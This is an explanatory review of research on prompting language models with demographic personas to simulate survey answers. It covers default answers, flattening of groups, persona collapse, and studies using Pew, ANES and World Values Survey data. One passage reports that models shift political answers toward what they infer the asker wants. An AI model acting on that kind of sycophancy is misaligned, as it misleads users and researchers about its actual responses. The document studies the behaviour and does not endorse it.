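# Default cultural and political values in language models given demographic personas

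## Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer opinion surveys, either with no assigned identity or as someone else. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, sex, country or party. For example, a researcher writes that the respondent is a Nigerian farmer or a Republican from Texas, and the model returns that person's supposed views on religion, immigration or the economy. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists have tried this as a cheap substitute for interviewing people. Many have found that the answers often stay too close to those the model gives without a persona.

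The World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, asks people how important God is in their lives. A researcher could put that question to a model in English three times, first with only the question and its answer options, then with "Answer as if you are from Kenya" added, and then with Great Britain in place of Kenya. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for 101 questions from the survey, 13 pairings of language and country, and four models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the persona prompt moved answers by 0.193 on average, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the largest change possible. But it brought them only 0.031 closer to the answers of real people in the countries concerned, leaving a distance of 0.313. Part of that distance is not error, because the study compared single answers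 with a whole population's spread of answers. Even a perfect guess at the most common answer would score above zero unless everyone in the country agreed.

### What a prompt changes

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of one, at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. The model's response to a multiple-choice question q is a probability distribution over the tokens that name the options o, written P(o | q). Adding a persona prompt p before the answer gives another distribution, P(o | p, q). The persona does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so it affects answers only while the prompt remains in the model's input.

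Asking a language model to answer as someone else can change its answers a lot. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an early Anthropic assistant, now long out of date, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no identity in the prompt, the model assigned 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% to "depends on the situation". When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%. About 31% of real Russians gave that answer, as did about 31% of Americans. The prompt therefore made the model much more disapproving than the people it was supposed to represent. This is only one item and one country, but it shows that a model can misrepresent a group by moving too far from its default as well as by staying too close to it.

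Researchers can read a model's answer probabilities directly when the software exposes them. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes doing this with three Llama 3.1 models from Meta. For each of 395 personas, the researchers ended the prompt with a ready-made answer naming one of five options and recorded the probability the model assigned to that ending. They repeated this for the other four options and scaled the five scores to add up to one. Researchers can also let the model answer and count the results, but this can hide how its probabilities are spread across the options. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, drew one answer per question at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors likelier answers, and lower values favor them more.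 At 0.3, a model that leans 60 to 40 between two options will return the likelier one about 79 times in 100.

The model's training also matters. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can continue a sermon, a campaign leaflet or a recipe, and has no settled speaker of its own. They then post-train it on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, which turns it into an assistant with a recognizable manner. The human feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested came mostly from North Americans working mostly in English. They note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread probability less evenly over the answer options than base models do. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, their model assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians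 chose it in the human survey.

### Ways of assigning an identity

Persona prompts have no standard wording. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and found that researchers made two separate choices, often without comment: how the model takes on the role, and how the prompt signals the persona's traits. The table lists the usual forms, along with two that resemble persona prompts but set a different task.

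| Form | Example | Whose identity it is |
|---|---|---|
| Direct role | "You are a Hispanic woman." | The model's |
| Third-person description | "Think of a Hispanic woman." | A person the model imagines |
| Interview | A transcript in which the respondent has already given her sex and ethnicity, followed by the survey question | The speaker whose part the model continues |
| Name as cue | "Ms. Hernandez" in place of any stated traits | Depends on the sentence around the name |
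| Third-person forecast | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | A person whose answer the model predicts |
| User's identity | "I am from Kenya." | The person asking |

Lutz and colleagues tested nine combinations of role format and trait wording on five openly available models. The survey part used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults. Using an interview format and using names both brought answers closer to those of the real groups, and both led to less stereotyped self-descriptions in separate writing tasks. Larger models did not simulate the groups better, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

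Small changes in wording can reverse an answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, studied cues about the user, such as names, stated traits and past conversations, across seven models. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 answers "yes" to a health question when it has no information about the user. It answers "no" when users state their gender, whether they are women, men or non-binary. It also answers "no" when given a typical woman's name, but still answers "yes" when given a typical man's name or a conversation history from any of the three groups. Over the whole study, average responses under different cues correlated strongly, but the gaps between groups varied with the cue and were larger under the most explicit cues. These cues described the user and did not assign the model a role, so the result applies to persona prompts only by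 analogy. But it fits what Lutz and colleagues found, and a study with a single wording can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the sentence that introduced it.

### Silicon samples

Much of the current work goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022), published in *Political Analysis* the following year. Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model has many biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than the single overall bias people usually discussed at the time. In their view, the right description of a person will bring out the matching bias. They used "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how accurately a model given such descriptions reproduces the patterns of attitudes in the corresponding human groups. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model gives as many such personas, in place of human respondents.

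"Out of One, Many" sets four criteria for fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from a person's, and they should be able to infer the simulated person's traits from it. The text should follow naturally from the description the model was given. Finally, the relations among traits, attitudes and behavior should match those in human data, a criterion called pattern correspondence.

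Argyle and colleagues ran three studies with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020. In one, GPT-3 listed words describing Democrats and Republicans from the standpoint of particular partisans, and human judges thought a person had written its lists about as often as they did for lists people had actually written. In another, the researchers turned participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about each person's presidential vote in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The correlation between GPT-3's answers and the votes people reported was around 0.9 or higher in each year, but much weaker among independents who leaned toward neither party. In the last study, GPT-3 filled in one missing survey answer at a time from a person's other answers, and the associations between answers were similar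 to those among real respondents. The researchers concluded that language models can effectively stand in for specific human groups in social science.

The voting result is real, but the task was easier than it looks because the backstories stated party and ideology, which predict most people's vote in the United States. Predicting an opinion that is not already clear from the prompt is harder. GPT-3 was also a base model, while most persona studies since have used post-trained assistants, so its success may not carry over to them.

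Later evidence is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found that models imitated people faithfully and others that they distorted groups. It also reports that, across 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, a method that turns the model's free text into ratings ranked the products nearly as reliably as people do when they take the same survey twice. For public opinion, by contrast, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys give poor estimates, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

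Some of the disagreement may come from researchers' own choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, identifies four such choices: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic detail goes into the prompt, and how the answer scale is handled. Researchers also disagree about what a silicon sample is for. In a skeptical essay, *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) grants that language models are excellent at prediction and says the dispute is over measurement, since a model can match a group's average and still show no variety within the group. This lack of variety is one of several things researchers mean when they say that simulated groups flatten.

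### The World Values Survey

Work outside the United States relies heavily on the World Values Survey for human answers. Since 1981, the survey's network of social scientists has interviewed representative national samples in almost 100 countries, in waves some years apart. The questions cover topics including religion, family, work, gender roles, trust in institutions, democracy and immigration. One typical question is whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. Studies of language models often use a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values.

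The survey also publishes individual records, so a researcher can build each persona from a real respondent. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) uses personas as brief as "Chinese, Buddhist". Taday Morocho and colleagues took up to eight traits from each American respondent's record, then asked two small models the same 31 questions with and without those traits in the prompt. Including the traits brought no clear overall gain, and results on most questions barely changed.

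Matching the survey closely is a limited goal. The survey was written for people, and Durmus and colleagues caution that it may not measure the same thing in a model. Even for people, it captures only part of what they value. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The abstract questionnaires only weakly reflected what the same communities prioritized in those situations.

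### The default answer, the character and the network

A model's default is the answer, or spread of answers, it gives to a question when no identity is assigned. Taday Morocho and colleagues get it by deleting the persona from an otherwise identical prompt. Wedgwood and colleagues use the reply to the plain question in English as the baseline for every country. A default depends on the wording and language of the question. In their study, changing only the language moved the four models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on their scale.

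A model's default answers may also depend on who it assumes is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political questionnaires with no identity attached, and separately asked them who was likely to be asking. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. On 30 sharply partisan questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that this person would want the answer Democrats prefer. When the prompt didn't specify an asker, answers to 500 partisan questions were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of items, depending on the model. This fell to 14–43% when the models were told that a conservative Republican was asking. It stayed within five points of the default when they were told that an academic was asking, as one would expect if the models had assumed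 an academic all along. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's report of what an asker wants may not reflect what drives its answers, but the measured shift in answers does not depend on those reports.

Even when a question names no persona, the model answers as a character. Post-training has made that character usually the assistant, so the default answer is the assistant's reply to whoever seems to be asking. The claim that a model leans left by default is therefore about the assistant in this setting, much as the claim that the model, speaking for Russians, condemns premarital sex is about its picture of Russians. A claim about the network itself would have to hold for any character the network is asked to play.

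If a model's simulated Kenyans, Britons and Texans were all less religious than the real ones, no single persona could explain the shared difference. The model might lean toward secular answers, lack information about religious people, or tend to choose the middle of an answer scale. Only the first of these seems much like a value. Researchers therefore need to find out what stays the same in a model's answers when the persona changes, and whether it is a value or something else.

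## What it means for simulated groups to flatten

Researchers often report that a model flattens the groups it simulates, but they do not all mean the same error. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports studies of four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It uses "flatten" to mean portraying a group's members as more alike than they are. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, use it to mean understating the differences between groups. Neither definition mentions the default answers a model gives without a persona, so a model can flatten a group in either sense without moving the group's answers toward that default.

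Simulated groups can show four distinct errors. Default pull means a simulated group's average moves away from the real group's and toward the default answer. Within-group narrowing means simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real members do. Between-group shrinkage means simulated groups differ from each other less than the real groups do, and between-group exaggeration means they differ more.

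In the formulas below, h is a real group's average answer to a question, s is the simulated group's average and d is the default. On a yes/no question, h, s and d are the shares answering yes. V is the variance of the answers within a group, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark two groups.

| Error | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default pull | (s − h) / (d − h) | 0 = matches the real group, 1 = sits at the default, negative = moved away from the default |
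| Within-group narrowing | V(simulated) / V(real) | Below 1 = narrowing |
| Between-group shrinkage | (s₁ − s₂) / (h₁ − h₂) | Between 0 and 1 = shrinkage |
| Between-group exaggeration | (s₁ − s₂) / (h₁ − h₂) | Above 1 = exaggeration |

The gap ratio in the last two rows can also fall below zero, which means the model puts the groups in the wrong order. The formula for default pull doesn't work when the real group already agrees with the default, because the distance between them is zero.

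Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. On a yes/no question where a share p says yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees. To compare questions with different scales, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) divides each question's variance by the square of the distance between its lowest and highest answers, then averages over questions. The researchers drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, once without a persona and once for each of ten groups. This design provides all the data the four formulas need.

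### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In one real group, 70% of people answer yes to a question, and in another, 30% do. Without a persona, the model answers yes 60% of the time.

Suppose first that each persona answer is a blend of 40% real view and 60% default. The first group's figure becomes 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64%, and the second's becomes 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 16, so default pull is 0.6 for both groups and the gap ratio is 0.4. But the variance within each group rises, from 0.21 to 0.23 in the first and from 0.21 to 0.25 in the second, because both have moved closer to an even split.

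Suppose instead that every simulated person gives their group's most common answer. The groups then say yes 100% and 0% of the time, with no variety within either group and a 100-point gap between them. There is no default pull, since both groups have moved away from 60%. On a second question, where the real groups say yes 70% and 55% of the time, the same rule gives 100% for both, so the gap disappears.

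| Invented case | Real groups | Simulated groups | Gap in points | Variety within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% real view, 60% default | 70% and 30% | 64% and 48% | 40 becomes 16 | Slightly higher |
| Commonest answer only | 70% and 30% | 100% and 0% | 40 becomes 100 | None |
| Commonest answer only, second question | 70% and 55% | 100% and 100% | 15 becomes 0 | None |

So one mechanism can exaggerate some differences and erase others. If a study finds exaggeration on questions where majorities disagree and shrinkage where they agree, both may have the same cause. Shrinkage alone is weak evidence of default pull, because it appears in both the first and third rows, and only in the first does it come from blending in the default.

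Detecting default pull requires running the model without a persona. A researcher who saw only 64% and 48% would know that the groups had moved closer together. If the blend is the same for every group, the researcher could also work out that they were converging on 60%. But 60% might be the model's default, or it might come from a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. If the model answered yes 90% of the time without a persona, something other than the default would be drawing the groups together.

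The baseline also has to come from the same procedure as the persona answers. If the researcher records only the likeliest answer, a default of 60% yes is recorded as 100% yes. Two groups that both lean yes are also recorded as 100%, so they appear to have moved all the way to the default even if the model's probabilities exactly match each group's real split. Groups whose majority disagrees with the default are more informative.

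*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for a model named JEV. With no identity assigned, JEV answered more like its simulated Americans than its simulated Saudis in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language. The exception was a third-person question in Arabic, where its answers for a respondent with no description were about midway between the two. This shows where the default lies, but to show default pull, the simulated Saudis' answers would also have to fall between the default and the answers of real Saudis.

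### Gaps between groups in real surveys

Some measurements show that models shrink the differences between groups, while others show that models exaggerate them. Wang and colleagues put questions from two American surveys to eleven openly available models, giving each model a real respondent's demographic record and eight of that person's other answers. For every pair of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points, they divided the simulated difference by the real one. The median ratio was 0.21 in both surveys, so a typical simulated difference was about a fifth of its real size.

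That median covers a wide range. Differences by household income kept 0.71 of their size, while some religious differences were reversed. In the human survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income. In seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the opposite error. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and on the World Values Survey. Simulated gaps between groups were two to four times the real ones. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) of the Pew Research Center, also reports exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

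Some of the conflict may come from how researchers collect answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the models' full answer probabilities. They point out that drawing one answer per simulated respondent can make a common attitude in a group look nearly unanimous, much as the most-common-answer rule does in the invented example. They also gave the models some of each respondent's own answers as well as the demographic label.

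Chen and colleagues mainly measure the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains. For confidence in banks, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to about 67% in the simulations. This share can rise even if the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose two groups of equal size average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale. If members typically differ from their group's average by 2.5 points, membership explains about 4% of the variation. If they differ by only half a point, it explains 50%. A figure like 67% therefore combines reduced variation within groups with exaggerated gaps between them. Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly, and the results show that exaggeration accounts for at least some of the increase.

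A comparison of many countries needs a measure that covers more than one pair. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) average the countries' answer distributions for each question, measure how far each country lies from that average, and take the mean over countries and questions:

CD = mean of D(p, p̄)

Here p is one country's distribution of answers to a question, and p̄ is the average distribution across all countries. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. We divide the simulated CD by the human CD and express the result as a percentage. Below 100%, the simulated countries differ less from one another than the real ones do, and above 100% they differ more.

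Chae and colleagues found both errors in the same four models. Simulated divergence was 184–501% of human divergence when the prompt gave only the respondent's country, and 14–59% when it gave a long profile with demographics, personality, beliefs and habits. These percentages are more extreme than the underlying gaps because this measure grows roughly with the square of the distance between distributions. By that rule, 501% means differences a little over twice their real size, and 14% means a little over a third.

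The way the researchers built the long profiles may have caused some of the shrinkage. They drew traits such as religion and political leaning from a fixed list without regard to country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans could have had much the same mix of beliefs. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this. Their measure also can't detect whether two countries have swapped places, because it records each country's distance from the average but not the direction.

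Their most useful result for interpreting other studies came from moving every country's real answers toward the average in steps, until all the countries were identical. On the World Values Survey questions, even these identical answers were only 9.3% as far from the real ones as a typical model's answers were. A simulation can therefore score well on average distance from human answers even if every country in it gives the same answers. By the same divergence measure, the long profiles came closest to the real distributions in six of eight combinations of model and survey, but they shrank the differences most in all eight.

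### Distance from the real group

Distance scores are still useful for one group at a time, provided the default is among the things compared. Let B be the model's answer without a persona, R its answer with one, and H the distribution of real people's answers. If d(x, y) is a distance between 0 and 1, four quantities follow:

- baseline gap = d(B, H)
- response gap = d(R, H)
- shift size = d(R, B)
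- directional alignment = baseline gap − response gap

Directional alignment is positive when the persona moves the model closer to the real group and negative when it moves the model further away. It cannot exceed the shift size.

Wedgwood and colleagues used these measures for country prompts. For options with no natural order, they used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options, they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale each answer would have to move. Changing "agree" to "strongly agree" therefore adds less to the distance than changing "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They divided the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale to keep it between 0 and 1.

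On a yes/no question, both distances equal the difference between the shares saying yes. For the invented group at 30%, with a default of 60% and a persona answer of 48%, the baseline gap is 0.30, the response gap is 0.18, and the shift and the alignment are both 0.12. When the persona's answer lies between the default and the real group, as here, the response gap divided by the baseline gap is the default pull, which is again 0.6. If the persona's answer had overshot the group and landed at 10%, the shift would have been 0.50 but the alignment only 0.10. The simulated Russians in Durmus and colleagues' study overshot by more. On the option "morally unacceptable" alone, the prompt moved the model from 30 points below the real share to 43 points above it, so its alignment was negative despite a very large shift.

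Single answers make these numbers harder to interpret, because even the best one leaves a gap when people in the group disagree. If 70% of a group says yes and the persona does too, the response gap is 0.30. On unordered questions, the smallest possible gap for a single answer is one minus the share of the group that chose the most common option. On an ordered five-point scale where 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose each option, the best single answer, the middle option, leaves a gap of 0.20.

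The same problem limits directional alignment. Suppose 55% of a group says yes, the default is "no" and the persona correctly switches to "yes". The baseline gap is 0.55 and the response gap is 0.45, so a complete correction scores only 0.10. If the default was already "yes", a correct persona scores zero. Low average alignment can therefore come from default pull, from groups that are nearly evenly split, or from a default that already matched the majority. Researchers also have to sample many answers or read the model's probabilities to measure within-group narrowing, because a single answer has no spread.

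A model could match a group's answers to every question and still fail to reproduce how those answers are related. In real populations, for example, people who value family highly also tend to favor respect for authority. Williams and colleagues compared such correlations across their ten groups, testing persona prompts against a version of the model with extra training on Reddit posts from each group. The extra training better matched the distribution of answers to each question. Persona prompts did slightly better on the correlations, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

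### Persona collapse

*The Chameleon's Limit* by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed study of variety among personas. The researchers use "persona collapse" to mean that a model given many different descriptions produces a population much less varied than people are. They tested eight post-trained models, four of them general assistants and four trained further for role-play. They randomly combined values of 26 traits, including age, country, politics, occupation, hobbies and personality, into 2,000 profiles, then removed those that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Each model played the remaining 1,144 personas on three tasks: a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. Only the personality questionnaire had human answers for comparison, from 2,058 Americans.

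Their main measure, coverage, treats each person's 44 answers as a point in space. The researchers marked out a neighborhood around every real person, reaching to one of that person's nearest human neighbors. Coverage is the share of these neighborhoods that contain at least one simulated persona. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the eight models. Even Qwen3-4B, the model that scored 0.80, showed much simpler variation than people did. Its answers varied in an estimated 7.3 independent directions, compared with 14.4 for humans.

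Xiao and colleagues also counted how many of the five answer options a population effectively used. If p is the share of personas choosing an option, the count is 1/Σp², which equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when all the options are equally common. The human average was 3.69, and seven of the eight models fell below it. The role-play model CoSER-Llama-8B scored lowest, at 1.36, and gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 4.49, but it also had the lowest coverage, and its personas varied mostly in ways that real people did not.

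The researchers recalculated the measures for random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. Coverage of the human population rose only slowly with more personas and stayed far short of what equally large samples of real people reached. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in one model, Qwen3-32B, left its coverage unchanged at 0.64. Extra role-play training lowered coverage in both cases where the researchers could compare models before and after it, from 0.47 to 0.16 in one and from 0.64 to 0.56 in the other.

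Models that followed their personas most faithfully produced the most polarized populations. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of five personality traits, and Xiao and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between these assigned levels and the questionnaire scores. In every model where this correlation exceeded 0.9, personas assigned "high" and "low" differed by more than six standard deviations, and in Qwen3-32B they differed by 13.7. The researchers compared this with ordinary group differences in personality, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. That comparison is harsh because those groups are not defined by their level of the trait. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people on a trait differ by about four standard deviations. The models still exceeded this, but by much less than the researchers' comparison suggests.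 The result concerns assigned personality, so it doesn't show that simulated liberals and conservatives polarize in the same way.

Many of the self-introductions left out some of the persona's traits. On average, 89% of the texts mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. The researchers detected mentions by keyword, so a text that conveyed class through a job or neighborhood would not have counted.

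On the moral dilemmas, assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The experiment had no human answers to these items, so we don't know how much ideology would explain among real people. The dilemmas asked whether the narrator or the other people involved were in the wrong, and many such quarrels may have little to do with politics. The prompt also told the model to judge as an impartial observer, which may have made it less likely to use the persona's politics. The experiment therefore can't show that personas fall back on a shared moral default. Xiao and colleagues also report no run without a persona, so their results can show narrowing but not whether any group moved toward the model's default.

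## Simulated American survey respondents

American opinion is the most heavily tested case, because the large academic surveys publish each respondent's traits alongside their answers. Most tests build personas from these records and compare the model's answers with the respondents' own. Only a few also run the model without a persona, which is needed to detect whether the personas' answers are skewed toward the model's defaults.

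### Two early studies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested models with and without a demographic identity in the prompt. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. For prompts with no identity, it compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of American adults as a whole and of 60 groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models were closest to people with moderate politics and low incomes, and OpenAI's instruction-trained models to liberals with high incomes and more education. One of the newest models tested gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

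The researchers then had the models answer as members of 22 groups, using 500 questions on which such groups often disagree. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to those of the group they were playing, but the models still matched poorly with the groups they had matched worst before. A pull toward the models' default views would produce this pattern. However, the score measures only how far a model's answers are from the group's, not in which direction, so some personas may instead have exaggerated their groups' views.

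*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, with personas copied from real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. For each persona, the model rated feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the simulated answers varied less. The researchers also estimated how much each trait, such as party or age, affects the ratings when the other traits stay the same. In 48% of cases, the estimates from simulated and real answers differed, and some effects had the opposite sign. Results from the same prompt also changed significantly over a three-month period.

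An earlier version of that paper also emphasized that simulated partisans were too extreme and too certain. The evidence therefore suggests that the simulations understate differences within groups and exaggerate differences between them. The main comparison is between personas and people, so it can't show whether any group moved toward the model's default.

### Abortion, immigration and 395 personas

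*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, by Dai Li, Linzhuo Li and Huilian Sophie Qiu, includes a run without personas. The researchers tested GPT-4 and the three Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2023 and 2024. They used two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on when the law should permit abortion and one on what to do about unauthorized immigrants. The 395 personas covered the combinations of sex, race, education level and religion found among the survey's respondents.

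With no persona, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly answered that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. Telling them the respondent's sex, race and education didn't change the most common answer, but adding religion changed it to allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. The most detailed personas moved the models' answers away from both the default and public opinion, which is the reverse of default pull. This is likely because the models treat any stated religion as a strong sign of opposition to abortion.

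The models' answers on immigration hardly changed, however many traits the prompt included. In nearly all of the 395 groups, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models put more than 95% of the probability on a single answer. Real respondents were that uniform in only about 30% of the groups. The models' answer appears to be the one that lets immigrants stay and become citizens if they meet certain requirements, which 55% of real respondents chose. Because this is the most common answer among Americans, a model that gave each group's most likely answer would look almost as constant as one that defaulted to it regardless of persona. The immigration question therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

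On both questions, the simulated answers vary less within demographic groups than real answers do, but the size of this narrowing is hard to judge. The survey had 6,475 respondents in 395 groups, an average of about 16 per group, and a group with only one member can't show any disagreement. The survey therefore probably understates how much people in these groups disagree, which would make the true narrowing larger than reported. The smallest Llama model kept more variety than the other models but was slightly less accurate on abortion.

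The study's accuracy score rewards narrowing. It measures how often the model's answer would match that of a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose 70% of a group says yes and the model says yes with probability q. The expected match rate is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q = 1. A model that always says yes matches 70% of the time, while one that reproduces the real 70–30 split matches only 58% of the time. On abortion, with groups weighted by their size in the population, GPT-4 scored 0.49. Drawing answers in each group's true proportions would have scored 0.44, so GPT-4 beat a perfect simulation of the groups.

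Li, Li and Qiu suggest that models give too narrow a range of answers for each group because developers train them to maximize this kind of match. That explanation fits post-training better than next-token training. A reward for pleasing as many raters as possible favors the majority answer. Next-token training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. That penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true proportions, so it doesn't train a base model to turn 70% into 100%.

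### The same question with and without a persona

Taday Morocho and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using records from the American part of the World Values Survey. They counted how often the model's answer matched the respondent's own across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

| Model | Random guessing | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
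| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither change is statistically significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues write in their summary that personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, but these totals don't support a claim that strong. Accuracy fell in some groups and rose in others. With Llama-2-13B, it fell from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job, and rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the 45 respondents with the least education. Qwen3-4B's accuracy for the least educated group rose by a similar amount. The largest shifts tended to occur in small groups, where a few answers can change the score a lot.

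These results would be expected if the models ignored their personas, but they don't prove that the models did. A persona could change a third of a model's answers without changing its accuracy, if it made as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The researchers could calculate default pull, since they collected answers under both conditions and know what the real people said, but they report accuracy instead of group averages. Both models are small, and one is very old, so a current frontier model might make much better use of the same traits.

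### Party labels

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, January 2026), an unfinished draft, covers far more models. Its tables list about 30, including several from 2025. The benchmark is the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which asked 17,673 Americans whether they supported 30 policies on abortion, guns, health care, immigration, trade and the environment. The researchers gave each model a respondent's demographic and political traits and had it answer as that person.

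The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, matched 72.1% of individual answers. Judging from the tables, always guessing the majority position would have been right about 57% of the time, so the personas were informative. Newer models improved little. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, matched 70.5% of answers, compared with 69.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 mini's estimates of support among the public as a whole were off by 14.0 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

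GPT-5 mini also labeled 89% of its answers as high-confidence. Those answers were 71.8% accurate, barely above its overall rate, so a researcher couldn't use the label to pick out the reliable ones. LG's Exaone 3.5 32B, which anyone can download, labeled only 40% of its answers as high-confidence, and 81.3% of those were correct.

All 31 models in the party comparison were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The table gives the median error across the 30 policies, in percentage points, for four of these models.

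| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

In a draft paper, Shor and colleagues found that models rely heavily on the stated party and produce Republicans who are more conservative than real ones. This suggests that a left-leaning default does not explain the errors in simulating Republicans. They also placed real and simulated respondents on a single left–right scale based on all 30 answers. The tables come with little explanation, but they appear to show simulated parties further apart than the real ones in 26 of 27 models. The excess distance was 94% for GPT-5 mini and 256% for Claude 3 Haiku.

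Those percentages probably overstate the exaggeration on any one policy. Real Republicans usually break with their party on a few issues, so a simulated Republican who never does scores as extreme on a scale that combines all the answers. Still, the models do exaggerate the differences between groups, because they follow the persona too closely. The draft includes no answers from models without a persona, so the models' default values could still be influencing answers on particular policies.

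The draft also reports that models are worse at simulating rare kinds of people, but the evidence comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone and is less clear than the summary suggests. The mean error was 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey, compared with 29.5 for all Republicans and 31.1 for Republican women. On this measure, being Republican reduced the model's accuracy more than being in a rare group did. Black Republicans did fare worse on another measure, apparently the share of policies on which the simulated majority matched the real one, which was 50% for them and 80% for Republicans overall. With 121 people, the real percentages are themselves uncertain by several points.

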